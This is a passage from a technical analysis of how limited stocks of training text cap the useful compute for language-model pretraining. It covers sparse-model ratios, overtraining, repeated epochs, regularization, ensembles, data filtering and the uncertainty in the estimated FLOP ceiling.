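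The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the task. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) varied the number of experts, the number active per token and the width of the layers. Performance on tasks that rely on memorized facts improved with more parameters, even inactive ones. Performance on reasoning tasks was best near 20 tokens per parameter and declined when the ratio was too low. The paper concludes that denser models preserve reasoning better when text is limited, and that greater sparsity helps when text is abundant.

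The ratio in that finding appears to count all parameters, since adding inactive experts lowers it. If so, 20 tokens per parameter means 160 per active parameter for a model with one eighth of its parameters active, and 640 for one with one thirty-second active. The ceilings for 400 trillion tokens would then be 6e27 and 1.5e27 FLOP. Abnar and colleagues' best models by loss were trained on far less text, only about 6 tokens per total parameter at 3e20 FLOP with 98% of experts inactive. A developer who cares mainly about reasoning may want more text for a sparse model than the loss would suggest.

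### Why a lower ceiling can still mean a better model

The ceilings of 4e27 FLOP for a sparse model and 4.8e28 FLOP for a dense one can't be compared directly, because a sparse model needs less compute to reach the same loss. Sarkar and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.82 for a model with 95% of its parameters inactive at 3e20 FLOP, which is within the range of their experiments. A model with half its parameters inactive needs about four times the compute to match that loss.

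The comparison changes when text, not compute, is the fixed quantity. The 95% sparse model in this example reads 163 billion tokens. If that were all the text available, its data-limited ceiling would be 3e20 FLOP, and the ceiling for the half-sparse model would be about 2.2e21. The formula gives these losses:

| Inactive parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
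| 95%, at its ceiling | 163 billion | 3e20 | 1.82 |
| 50%, at its ceiling | 163 billion | 2.2e21 | 1.76 |
| 95%, same compute as the 50% model | 163 billion | 2.2e21 | 1.66 |

At their respective ceilings, the denser model is better, but it has used more than seven times the compute. With the same text and compute, the sparse model is clearly better, even though it is past its ceiling and has fewer tokens per active parameter than is optimal. The sparse model's lower ceiling means that further compute would be better used if more text were available, not that the developer should have trained a dense model instead.

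If the small-scale pattern holds, a model with one thirty-second of its parameters active would need 240 tokens per active parameter. Trained on 400 trillion tokens, it would have 1.7 trillion active parameters and about 53 trillion in total. A dense model at 40 tokens per parameter would have 10 trillion parameters and take six times as much compute to train. The sparse model could store more information and would also take much less compute to run.

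Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well on most tests, including general knowledge and language understanding. The denser models did better on reading comprehension, possibly because they use more compute on each token when answering. Letting a sparse model write out its reasoning may close some of this gap. In a small test on school mathematics problems, a sparse model from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family gained more accuracy from each additional word of reasoning than the trend among the family's dense models predicted for its number of active parameters.

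## Training smaller or larger models than the optimum on the same text

The ceiling of 5e28 FLOP applies to models trained at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Many developers prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and they use up the text with less compute. To use more compute on the same text, a developer has to train a larger model, go over the text more times, or do both.

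### Smaller models and the cost of using them

Once training ends, a model needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If it processes I tokens for its users over its lifetime, the total compute is 6ND for training plus 2NI for use.

With 9.6e27 FLOP, a developer can train a model of 8.9 trillion parameters on 179 trillion tokens (20 per parameter) or one of 4 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens (100 per parameter). Under the loss formula with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, the smaller model ends with a slightly higher loss. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could reach that loss with 7.0e27 FLOP and 7.6 trillion parameters. Compared with this 7.6-trillion-parameter model, the overtrained one takes 2.6e27 more FLOP to train but saves 7.3e12 FLOP on every token it later processes, so it uses less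 compute in total after about 360 trillion tokens of use. It also needs 400 trillion tokens of training text instead of 153 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues built a small economic model to estimate how far developers would go. The developer chooses the model size, the amount of text and a price P per token to maximize profit:

I × (P − 2N) − 6ND

Total compute for training and use is fixed, and the number of tokens sold depends on quality and price:

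I = I₀ × (reducible loss)^(−r) × P^(−h)

The reducible loss is the total loss minus E, the part of the loss that no model can remove. A high r means customers care a lot about quality, and a high h means they care about price.

| r | h | Most profitable policy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.1 | close to compute-optimal |
| 7 | 2 | about 5 times overtrained |
| 10 | 2.4 | overtraining grows with compute, reaching about 100 times at 5e25 FLOP |

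Villalobos and colleagues chose these values by reasoning rather than from sales data. They argue, for example, that r must exceed about 7, because otherwise a larger training run would not increase profit. The model leaves out the cost of collecting text. They settled on fivefold overtraining as reasonable, but practice varies widely. They estimate that Llama 3 8B was trained at close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio and Llama 3 70B at about 10 times, and note that the largest models tend to be less overtrained because overtraining them is so expensive.

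Fivefold overtraining means 100 tokens per parameter, so the ceiling is 6D²/100. For 400 trillion tokens, that is 9.6e27 FLOP, a fifth of the compute-optimal ceiling. The paper's figure is about 6e27 FLOP, which matches a stock of about 320 trillion tokens. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Villalobos and colleagues expect overtrained models to use up the text a year earlier, when the web will have grown less. But removing one year of 7% growth only lowers the stock to about 374 trillion tokens and the ceiling to 8.4e27 FLOP. The paper does not explain the rest of the difference.

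This lower ceiling comes from a commercial choice that a developer can reverse. After training a model of 4 trillion parameters on all 400 trillion tokens, the developer could train one of 20 trillion parameters, the compute-optimal size, on the same text for 4.8e28 FLOP. This fivefold increase in compute would lower the reducible loss by 29%, compared with 25% from the same increase for a developer who had used 20 tokens per parameter all along. But the larger model would cost five times as much per token to run.

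### Larger models on a single pass

Beyond the compute-optimal ceiling, a developer who reads the text only once can still add parameters. The reducible loss is

A/N^α + B/D^β

and with D fixed, a larger model shrinks only the first term. Even an infinitely large model would keep the second, so there is a limit to what this approach can gain.

To express the limit as compute, start from a compute-optimal run on D tokens. At the optimum, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the parameter term is β/α times the data term. The whole reducible loss is then

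((α + β)/α) × B/D^β

An infinitely large model would lower this to B/D^β. A compute-optimal run could reach the same loss by using more text, D′, such that

((α + β)/α) × B/D′^β = B/D^β

which gives

D′/D = ((α + β)/α)^(1/β)

Along the compute-optimal path, N grows as D^(β/α), so compute grows as D^((α + β)/α). Raising D′/D to that power gives the increase in compute:

((α + β)/α)^((α + β)/(αβ))

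With the corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, D′ is about 7.1 times D and the compute factor is about 56. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would therefore lower the loss no more than a 56-fold increase in compute with enough fresh text to match. Neither factor depends on D or the constants A, B and E, so the limit is the same for any stock of text.

The table shows what finite increases in model size are worth by the same formula.

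| Model size and compute, relative to the compute-optimal run | Equivalent increase with enough fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 times |
| 10 times | 6.4 times |
| 100 times | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 34 times |
| no limit | 56 times |

Villalobos and colleagues simulated this approach with a stock of 300 trillion tokens and concluded that two to three orders of magnitude more compute could provide up to two orders of magnitude of progress, measured in compute-optimal scaling. They expected progress to continue for three to six years, but at a slowing rate. The formula gives smaller gains of 1.3 orders of magnitude for a hundredfold increase in compute and 1.5 for a thousandfold increase. Their upper figure is close to the formula's limit for an infinitely large model, particularly if gains are measured from 20 tokens per parameter. That starting point is 2.7e28 FLOP, below the formula's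 optimum of 3.9e28, and it raises the limit to a factor of 81.

The factor of 56 depends on the exponents. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the same formula to small single-pass runs on two collections of web text. Their exponents for FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered collection, give a factor of 57. Their exponents for the broader FineWeb, 0.300 and 0.427, give about 150, and Qin and colleagues' exponents for another collection give about 230. Much of the added gain is unattainable in practice. With the FineWeb exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute still gives a factor of only 27.

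These gains are small in absolute terms because little reducible loss remains. Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.157. A model with 20 trillion parameters trained on 400 trillion tokens would have 0.021, and an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have 0.0095.

The derivation also assumes that extra parameters never make a model worse, which may be too optimistic. Because the formula adds separate terms for size and text, it implies that a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with repeated training on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens, and found that having less text hurt larger models more. Bryant and Liu, whose scaling law includes a term for overfitting, find that any finite dataset has a best model size, and that larger models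 do worse even with unlimited compute. They observed this in small networks that classify handwritten digits, where the best size for 60,000 training images was around 250,000 parameters. The best size can change with the training settings.

### Growing the model and the epochs together

A developer can also divide the extra compute between a larger model and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues studied this choice with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and up to 16 epochs. They added a penalty for repetition to the loss formula:

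L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The third term counts repeated tokens as fully useful. The last term is zero for a single epoch and grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model. With ordinary training settings, the fitted δ was about 1.7, so each additional epoch did more harm than the one before.

When the text is fixed and the compute budget grows, the lowest predicted loss at first comes from training a larger model for more epochs. Past a certain budget, it comes from training a still larger model for fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the configurations that three scaling laws predicted to be best. The table gives each model's size, number of epochs and perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better).

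| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann and colleagues' law, treating repeats as fresh | Muennighoff and colleagues' law | Lovelace and colleagues' law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5e18 | 280 million, 12 epochs: 25.3 | 500 million, 7 epochs: 23.9 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 22.9 |
| 500 million | 1e19 | 390 million, 8 epochs: 19.0 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 18.7 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 18.5 |
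| 500 million | 2e19 | 700 million, 10 epochs: 20.4 | 950 million, 7 epochs: 19.3 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs: 17.7 |

The larger model with fewer epochs did best each time. The last two rows also include a direct test of repetition. A 700-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 18.5 after five epochs over 500 million tokens, while a model of the same size trained for ten epochs over the same amount of text had 20.4, so doubling the compute made the result worse.

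Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the loss formula. These came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' single-pass runs poorly. After a refit, the formula hardly reduced the value of surplus parameters, and the advice changed to larger models and fewer epochs.

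Chai and Xiong looked for the point where more compute stops helping. They combined a loss curve for fresh text with their measured penalty for repetition, then found the best model size and number of epochs for each compute budget. Up to a point, both grew roughly as the square root of compute. The predicted loss then reached a minimum, and within the range of their experiments, further compute raised it.

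For 0.5 billion unique tokens, the minimum was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. The compute is

6 × 1.64e8 × 5.3 × 5e8 = 2.6e18 FLOP

or about 10.4U². For 1 billion tokens, the minimum was at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs, which takes 1.0e19 FLOP, or 10.0U². A single compute-optimal pass takes 0.3U², so the useful compute was about 33 times as large.

If the multiple stayed at 10, loss would stop improving at 1e29 FLOP for 100 trillion unique tokens, with a model of about 30 trillion parameters. That is only about twice the usual ceiling of 5e28 FLOP, which assumes several epochs. The 1e29 estimate also extrapolates over five orders of magnitude in data, from models that Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay.

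Their separate runs on a fixed text support the existence of a minimum, but don't show where it would be at a much larger scale. With 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion parameters did so after fewer than 4. Models with 59 million parameters or fewer were not clearly getting worse after 64 epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues' law shows that such small runs are weak evidence about training on 100 trillion tokens. They fitted it separately for standard and strong weight decay, and the two fits lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model of 5 trillion parameters should repeat its data. With standard weight decay, a second epoch would add a penalty of about 0.04 to the loss, while the entire data term is only 0.005, so repetition would be harmful from the start. With strong weight decay, the second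 epoch would lower the data term by about 0.0003 and add a penalty of only about 0.00001, so the benefit of repetition would far outweigh the penalty.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, examined the same law for different amounts of text. As compute grows, the predicted loss for small datasets reaches a minimum and then rises, but for large datasets it keeps falling, because the developer can stop repeating text and put all the compute into a larger model. The 10U² rule may therefore not apply to a very large stock of text.

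### Spending 5e29 FLOP with too little text

Suppose a developer has 5e29 FLOP, ten times the familiar ceiling, and must choose how to divide it between model size and epochs. The model is a very sparse mixture of experts, with one thirtieth of its parameters active and a compute-optimal ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter. With unlimited text, the best size would be √(5e29/(6 × 240)), or about 19 trillion active parameters, and the model would need about 4,500 trillion tokens.

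Now suppose the developer has only 180 trillion unique tokens, a twenty-fifth of that amount. This is near the top of the range for filtered web text, so the developer might have to include images, audio or video. The developer could keep the same model size and repeat the text 25 times, or make the model five times as large and repeat the text five times.

| Plan | Active parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Tokens processed |
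|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited text | 19 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 1 | 4,500 trillion |
| Same model, more epochs | 19 trillion | 180 trillion | 25 | 4,500 trillion |
| Larger model, fewer epochs | 93 trillion | 180 trillion | 5 | 900 trillion |

All three plans take about 5e29 FLOP. Lovelace and colleagues' tests favor the larger model. With 8 to 12 times less unique text than was optimal under the ordinary loss formula, the best configurations used models 1.8 to 3.1 times the formula's optimal size and trained them for three to five epochs. Splitting a 25-fold shortage evenly, with five times the parameters and five epochs, follows the same pattern. But the tests used at most 2e19 FLOP, so applying their results here means extrapolating across about ten orders of magnitude in compute.

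Five epochs may also be too many. Under Qin and colleagues' equation, repeated text loses so much value in very large models that five epochs here would be worth less than 1.1 epochs. The best plan would then be close to a single epoch with about 460 trillion active parameters.

A model with 93 trillion active parameters also takes about five times as much compute per token to run as one with 19 trillion. The larger model would have about 2,800 trillion parameters in total, which would fill 1,400 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A developer who had planned to overtrain a small model to save compute in use would instead have to undertrain a large one.

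### Regularization and ensembles

Overfitting depends on a model's size, its training text and how developers train it. Techniques that discourage memorization, such as weight decay, are called regularization. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute.

With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, loss fell steadily as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters for every unique token. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best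 model trained with standard settings.

Lovelace and colleagues found the same effect in tests on 250 million tokens. With standard weight decay, doubling the compute from 5e18 to 1e19 FLOP worsened perplexity from 22.9 to 23.1. With ten times the weight decay, the same increase improved it from 21.7 to 20.3. But strong weight decay raised the loss of models trained for one epoch, so it is useful mainly when text is scarce.

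Masking part of the text is another form of regularization. Xu and colleagues trained models to predict the next token both from normal passages and from copies with some tokens randomly masked. In runs on 200 million to 400 million tokens, adding this method to strong weight decay had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much unique text. If that gain held for a large stock, the ceiling would rise by a factor of about 1.7 under the square rule, but the second copy adds computation to every training step.

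Developers can lower the loss further with an ensemble. Instead of one large model, they train several smaller ones on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and average their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues had estimated for an infinitely large single model. They estimate that an unlimited number of infinitely large models would reach 3.17, a loss for which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reached a loss for which the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much. The advantage stayed roughly constant in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

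Averaging separately trained models may help because they make partly different errors, which averaging reduces. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang and Miao, 2026) found, in experiments and a simplified mathematical model, that averaging lets training continue for longer before the loss on new text begins to rise. In their theory, as compute increases, the best number of models grows at least as fast as the training time of each one.

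All this takes far more compute than an efficient run. Training a single model of 1.4 billion parameters for eight epochs on 200 million tokens uses about 1.3e19 FLOP, or 340U², which is more than 1,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass. The model performed about as well as the best standard model would with twice as much text. At 340U², training on 100 trillion tokens would take 3.4e30 FLOP.

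An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member processes each token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute through distillation, in which a small model learns partly from text that the ensemble generates. A single 300-million-parameter model kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models that size. A developer can therefore use the extra compute during training and still get a model that needs little compute to run.

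Baron and colleagues combined tuned settings and ensembles into a training plan for any compute budget. From many small runs, they fitted rules for the learning rate and weight decay. The rules increase weight decay for larger models and more epochs, and reduce it for larger datasets. They tested the plan on 100 million tokens. An earlier recipe with fixed settings reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 1e19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. The new plan reached 3.27 at the same budget and less than 3.20 at 1e20 FLOP, the largest budget they tried. Tuning without ensembles also helped, but the loss eventually rose again as compute increased.

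The table compares the point at which loss stopped improving under different recipes. The last column applies the same multiple of U² to 100 trillion tokens. This column shows how much the recipe matters, but it isn't a forecast, partly because the multiple may change with the amount of text.

| Recipe | Unique tokens | Compute at the lowest loss | Multiple of U² | Same multiple at 100 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
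|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong, no weight decay | 0.5 to 1 billion | 2.6e18 to 1.0e19 | 10 | 1e29 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' law, strong weight decay | 100 million | about 1e18 | 100 | 1e30 |
| Earlier recipe as run by Baron and colleagues | 100 million | 1e19 | 1,000 | 1e31 |
| Baron and colleagues, tuned settings and ensembles | 100 million | still improving at 1e20 | more than 10,000 | more than 1e32 |

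Baron and colleagues estimate that adding a second model to form an ensemble becomes worthwhile at about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP. For U = 100 trillion tokens, that is roughly 6e30 FLOP, more than 100 times the usual ceiling. With less compute than that, training one larger model would be better.

### Whether the ceiling is a wall

Returns to extra compute worsen gradually past the ceiling. At the compute-optimal split, a small amount of extra compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes into more parameters or more text, so the first small increase past the ceiling is as useful as the last one before it.

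At the recent pace of growth, the decline would take several years. Suppose that compute grows fivefold each year after a developer reaches the ceiling, and that all the added compute goes into a larger model trained on the same effective stock. By the corrected loss formula, the first year's growth would reduce loss as much as a 4.0-fold increase in compute under compute-optimal scaling. The equivalent increase would fall to 2.7-fold in the second year, 1.9-fold in the third and 1.5-fold in the fourth. With enough fresh text, it would be fivefold every year.

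Developers can therefore train past the ceiling, but with worsening returns. In some small experiments, more compute eventually made the model worse, but better regularization raised the point at which this happened by orders of magnitude. A developer's budget may set the limit instead, since by the fourth year the run would cost 625 times as much as one at the ceiling but perform only as well as a run with enough text and about 31 times the ceiling's compute.

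## How uncertain the ceiling is

The effective stock is a product of three uncertain numbers. Writing them out gives the ceiling in terms of all four inputs:

C = 6(S·q·e)²/t

The ceiling depends on the raw stock of text in tokens (S), the usable share (q), the gain from repetition (e) and the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter (t). Doubling S, q or e quadruples the ceiling, while doubling t halves it. If the estimates of S, q and e are each 30% too high, the estimated ceiling will be almost five times too high.

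### Changing one input at a time

Villalobos and colleagues give 95% intervals for two inputs, the raw stock of the indexed web (130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens) and the usable share (10% to 40%). Repetition could plausibly add anything from no gain to their cap of five. Tokens per parameter could plausibly range from 20, the usual figure for dense models, to 240, the figure for very sparse models in *Slowdown After 2028*.

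The central value for the raw stock is the published median, 510 trillion tokens. The central values for the other inputs are the geometric means of the ends of their ranges, which are 20%, 2.24 and 69. The effective stock is then 510 trillion × 0.2 × 2.24, or 228 trillion tokens, and the ceiling is 6 × (2.28e14)²/69, or about 4.5e27 FLOP. The table shows the ceiling when one input at a time is set to each end of its range and the others stay at their central values.

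| Input | Range | Ceiling at the low end (FLOP) | Ceiling at the high end (FLOP) | Ratio of the two ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock, S | 130 to 2,100 trillion | 2.9e26 | 7.6e28 | 260 |
| Usable share, q | 10% to 40% | 1.1e27 | 1.8e28 | 16 |
| Repetition gain, e | 1 to 5 | 9.0e26 | 2.3e28 | 25 |
| Tokens per parameter, t | 20 to 240 | 1.6e28 | 1.3e27 | 12 |

The raw stock affects the ceiling far more than any other input, and is the only one that can raise it above 5e28 FLOP by itself. Tokens per parameter has a wider range than the repetition gain but changes the ceiling less, because the formula does not square it.

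### Changing all four at once

The four inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so combining the extremes would exaggerate the uncertainty. It is better to treat each input as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true value is then as likely to be twice the central estimate as half of it. Multiplying and dividing independent log-normal quantities gives another log-normal quantity, so the calculation needs no simulation.

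The range for the raw stock extends about 4 times above and below its central value, which becomes a factor of about 16 in the ceiling because the ceiling scales with the square of the stock. The corresponding factors are 4 for the usable share, 5 for the repetition gain and 3.5 for tokens per parameter. The logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squared logarithms of these four factors.

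| Input | Factor in the ceiling, each way | Base-10 logarithm | Square | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock | 16.2 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 56% |
| Usable share | 4 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 14% |
| Repetition gain | 5 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 19% |
| Tokens per parameter | 3.5 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 11% |
| All four | 41 | 1.61 | 2.60 | 100% |

The estimated ceiling is 4.5e27 FLOP, with a 95% range from 1.1e26 to 1.8e29 FLOP, a factor of about 41 in each direction. Knowing the size of the raw stock exactly would reduce that factor to 12. Knowing any other single input exactly would only reduce it to about 30.

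Much of the uncertainty comes from one measurement, the number of pages in Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues give ranges for that number, the text per page and the size of a token. If the three quantities are independent and log-normally distributed, these ranges nearly reproduce the published interval for the stock, and the page count accounts for almost 90% of the spread. It would then account for close to half of the variance in the ceiling.

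The published interval may also be too narrow. Villalobos and colleagues use Google's index as a stand-in for the whole indexed web and expect the two to agree only within a factor of 2 to 5. Uncertainty in the page count, page length and token size already accounts for nearly all of the interval's width, so the interval includes little allowance for this mismatch. Allowing for a threefold error either way would raise the uncertainty in the ceiling from a factor of 41 to about 75.

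### How far to trust the ranges

The result is only as reliable as these ranges, which are illustrative. The first two are published intervals that rest partly on judgment. The other two are low and high values that researchers have used, and nobody has shown that they contain the true value 95% of the time. The range for tokens per parameter leaves out some published values, including ratios below 20 implied by two of the fitted trends for dense models.

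Tokens per parameter is also partly a choice. A developer knows whether a model will be dense or sparse, so averaging over both gives a ceiling for a model that nobody plans to build. It is more informative to fix the ratio and let the other three inputs vary:

| Tokens per parameter | Central ceiling (FLOP) | 95% range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6e28 | 4.7e26 to 5.2e29 |
| 240 | 1.3e27 | 3.9e25 to 4.3e28 |

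The low ends are unlikely because they correspond to an effective stock of about 40 trillion tokens, and Meta has already trained a model on roughly that many. They are still possible, since some of Meta's tokens may not have been public human writing.

In the example, the ceiling has only about a one in ten chance of exceeding the familiar 5e28 FLOP, mostly because of the assumptions about the repetition gain and the ratio. If the repetition gain runs from 3 to 5 instead of 1 to 5, and the ratio is fixed at 20, the central ceiling rises to 4.7e28 FLOP with the same raw stock and usable share. The familiar figure is therefore quite reasonable for dense models if a repetition gain near 1 is ruled out.

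### Looser filters and the value of text

The calculation so far assumes that the inputs are independent. In practice, a developer chooses the filter, the number of epochs and the model size together, and each choice changes the effect of the others.

The formula counts every token that passes the filter as equally useful, so a looser filter always raises the ceiling, even if the extra text is poor. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested when the extra text is useful. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DCLM pool of 240 trillion unfiltered tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on raw and filtered versions. A filter imitating RefinedWeb kept 13% of the tokens, and the DCLM-Baseline filter kept 2.1%.

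On the smallest sample, raw text produced the worst models when compute was scarce. With plentiful compute it produced the best ones, if the model had at least 330 million parameters. On larger samples, raw text needed more training to overtake filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch over 670 million raw tokens to beat a model trained on RefinedWeb-filtered text, three epochs over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion.

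Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the whole pool in two ways, first assuming 600 tokens per parameter, following DeepSeek V4, and then assuming four epochs. Both put the crossover near 1e30 FLOP. By the 6 FLOP rule, the first assumption implies a model of 17 trillion parameters trained for about 42 epochs, while the second implies a model of about 174 trillion parameters. Because these runs are so different, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

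A single pass over the pool at 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.7e28 FLOP. On this evidence, raw text would outperform filtered text only at nearly 60 times that compute. Filtering should therefore still help a run near the ceiling, and setting the usable share to 100% would count a great deal of text that does not yet improve the model. But 13% is probably too low for a developer who trains in many languages, because the filtering includes an English filter, which on its own kept only 28% of the tokens.

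*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best filter loosens as compute grows. Its fitted rule for the percentage of tokens to keep is

F = 4e-5 × C^0.25

which gives 4% at 1e20 FLOP and about 13% at 1e22. Extended further, the rule would keep everything at 4e25 FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the crossover that Mohri and colleagues predict. The paper warns that a different curve may fit better as the share approaches 100%, so the rule is no guide to runs near the ceiling. The two papers agree that the usable share rises with compute, but they don't determine its value at 1e28 FLOP.

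Lower-quality text may also require more tokens per parameter. If a looser filter doubled both the usable share of text and the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the ceiling would double instead of quadrupling.

### Strict filters and more epochs

A developer who filters strictly has less text and will probably repeat it more. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared training on text that passed the RefinedWeb filter with training on DCLM-Baseline, which keeps roughly the best tenth of that text. At several compute budgets, ten epochs on the smaller set gave a better average score across 22 tests than one epoch on the larger set.

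Under the effective-data formula, ten epochs are equivalent to 7.8 passes over fresh text. The smaller set, repeated ten times, therefore counts as only 78% as much text as the larger set read once, and its ceiling is 39% lower. Yet the smaller set produced the better model, because its text was of higher quality, which the formula doesn't take into account.

This result depended on weight decay. With 12.6 billion parameters and 252 billion training tokens, a model trained for ten epochs on the smaller set scored 0.489 with the usual weight decay and 0.523 with twice as much. A model trained for a single epoch on fresh text of the same quality scored 0.550. Fang and colleagues add that repeating the best text many times would probably work less well than making a few passes over the larger set if data were much scarcer than compute.

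*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found a similar limit. As training went on, a small high-quality dataset stopped helping, and a larger one of somewhat lower quality overtook it. The paper concludes that when good text is scarce, loosening the filter is better than repeating too much. High values of e therefore tend to go with low values of q, so the loosest filter and the largest gain from repetition are less likely to occur together than the independent calculation implies.

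### Tokens per parameter and more epochs

A higher number of tokens per parameter lowers the ceiling, but it may also make repetition more useful. Lovelace and colleagues show why in the simplest version of their scaling law, where the penalty for repetition is

P × (R − 1) × N/U

P is a constant, R is the number of epochs, N is the model size and U is the stock of unique tokens. Doubling the unique tokens per parameter halves the penalty for each extra epoch. Strong weight decay reduces P by about 70%, so a model can train for about three times as many extra epochs for the same penalty. Fang and colleagues likewise found that models with more tokens per parameter could repeat strictly filtered text more times before it lost its advantage over more loosely filtered text.

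In Chai and Xiong's fit, the average repeat falls to half the value of fresh text at 5.5 epochs with 20 tokens per parameter, and at about 10 epochs with 240. They say this is because extra text per parameter reduces the harm from repetition faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text.

If a developer always stops at the half-value point, training is worth 3.3 fresh passes through the data at 20 tokens per parameter and 5.5 at 240. With 102 trillion usable tokens, the ceiling is 3.3e28 FLOP at the lower ratio and 8e27 FLOP at the higher one. The higher ratio therefore lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 4. If the gain from repetition were the same at both ratios, the factor would be 12.

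The offset may not apply to sparse models, which are the main reason to expect a ratio as high as 240. Chai and Xiong trained dense models, so their results cannot show whether active or total parameters determine how much a model memorizes. If one thirtieth of a model's parameters are active, 240 tokens per active parameter is only 8 per total parameter. If total parameters determine memorization, the half-value point comes at about 4.4 epochs, and the sparse model's ceiling is only 1.9e27 FLOP. Moving from dense to sparse would then lower the ceiling by a factor of 17.

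Qin and colleagues inferred the opposite relationship even for dense models, with repeats worth less at higher ratios. If the logarithms of e and t have a moderate correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty in the worked example falls from a factor of 41 to 31. It rises to 53 if the correlation is −0.5, as their result would suggest.

The link between strict filtering and repetition also narrows the range. Adding a correlation of −0.5 between q and e to the first case reduces the factor from 31 to 22. The experiments give some support for the direction of these correlations, but their strengths are guesses. Even with the correlations included, the ceiling is uncertain by more than an order of magnitude each way.

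The raw stock and the gain from repetition look closer to independent. A larger stock supports a larger model, and Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs barely changes when text and model size grow together. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

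### Why Nesov's ceilings differ

Published estimates of the ceiling for text range from below 1e27 to almost 1e30 FLOP. Most of the spread comes from different ways of counting repetition and different choices of ratio.

Vladimir Nesov's *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* estimates a ceiling of 1.6e29 FLOP, assuming 100 trillion tokens, 20 epochs and 150 tokens per parameter. Nesov roughly doubles the ratio of about 70 that the Llama 3 trend gives at that scale, because the best ratio in Muennighoff and colleagues' small runs rose to about 30 at 20 epochs and 40 at 60 epochs. Those runs used about 5e18 FLOP, and Nesov treats them as weak evidence. Nesov considers ratios from 20 to 200 plausible at high compute, which for 2,000 trillion training tokens implies a ceiling between 1.2e29 and 1.2e30 FLOP.

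Nesov counts five times as many tokens as the usual calculation, which multiplies the ceiling by 25, and uses a ratio of tokens to parameters that is 7.5 times as high, which divides it by 7.5. These changes partly offset each other, so the resulting ceiling is only 3.3 times the usual 4.8e28 FLOP.

Nesov also gives figures for a smaller stock of 50 trillion tokens: 8e26 FLOP for a single pass, 8e28 for 16 epochs and 9e29 for 60. The first figure follows from a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The other two imply ratios of about 48 and 60, which fits Nesov's view that repeating the data raises the best ratio from 20 toward 60.

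Going from 16 to 60 epochs multiplies the compute by 11, but by the effective-data formula it only raises the value of the text from 10.6 to 16.1 times that of a single pass. Nesov describes the last repetitions as barely useful. 9e29 FLOP is better understood as the most compute that might still improve the model at all than as the compute for an efficient training run.

In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028*, also by Nesov, returned to 100 trillion tokens but assumed a very sparse model with 240 tokens per active parameter. Fourteen epochs would then allow about 5e28 FLOP, less than a third of the 2024 ceiling. Nesov doubts that so much repetition would work well, but considers five epochs nearly as good as fresh text. Five epochs would allow 6e27 FLOP.

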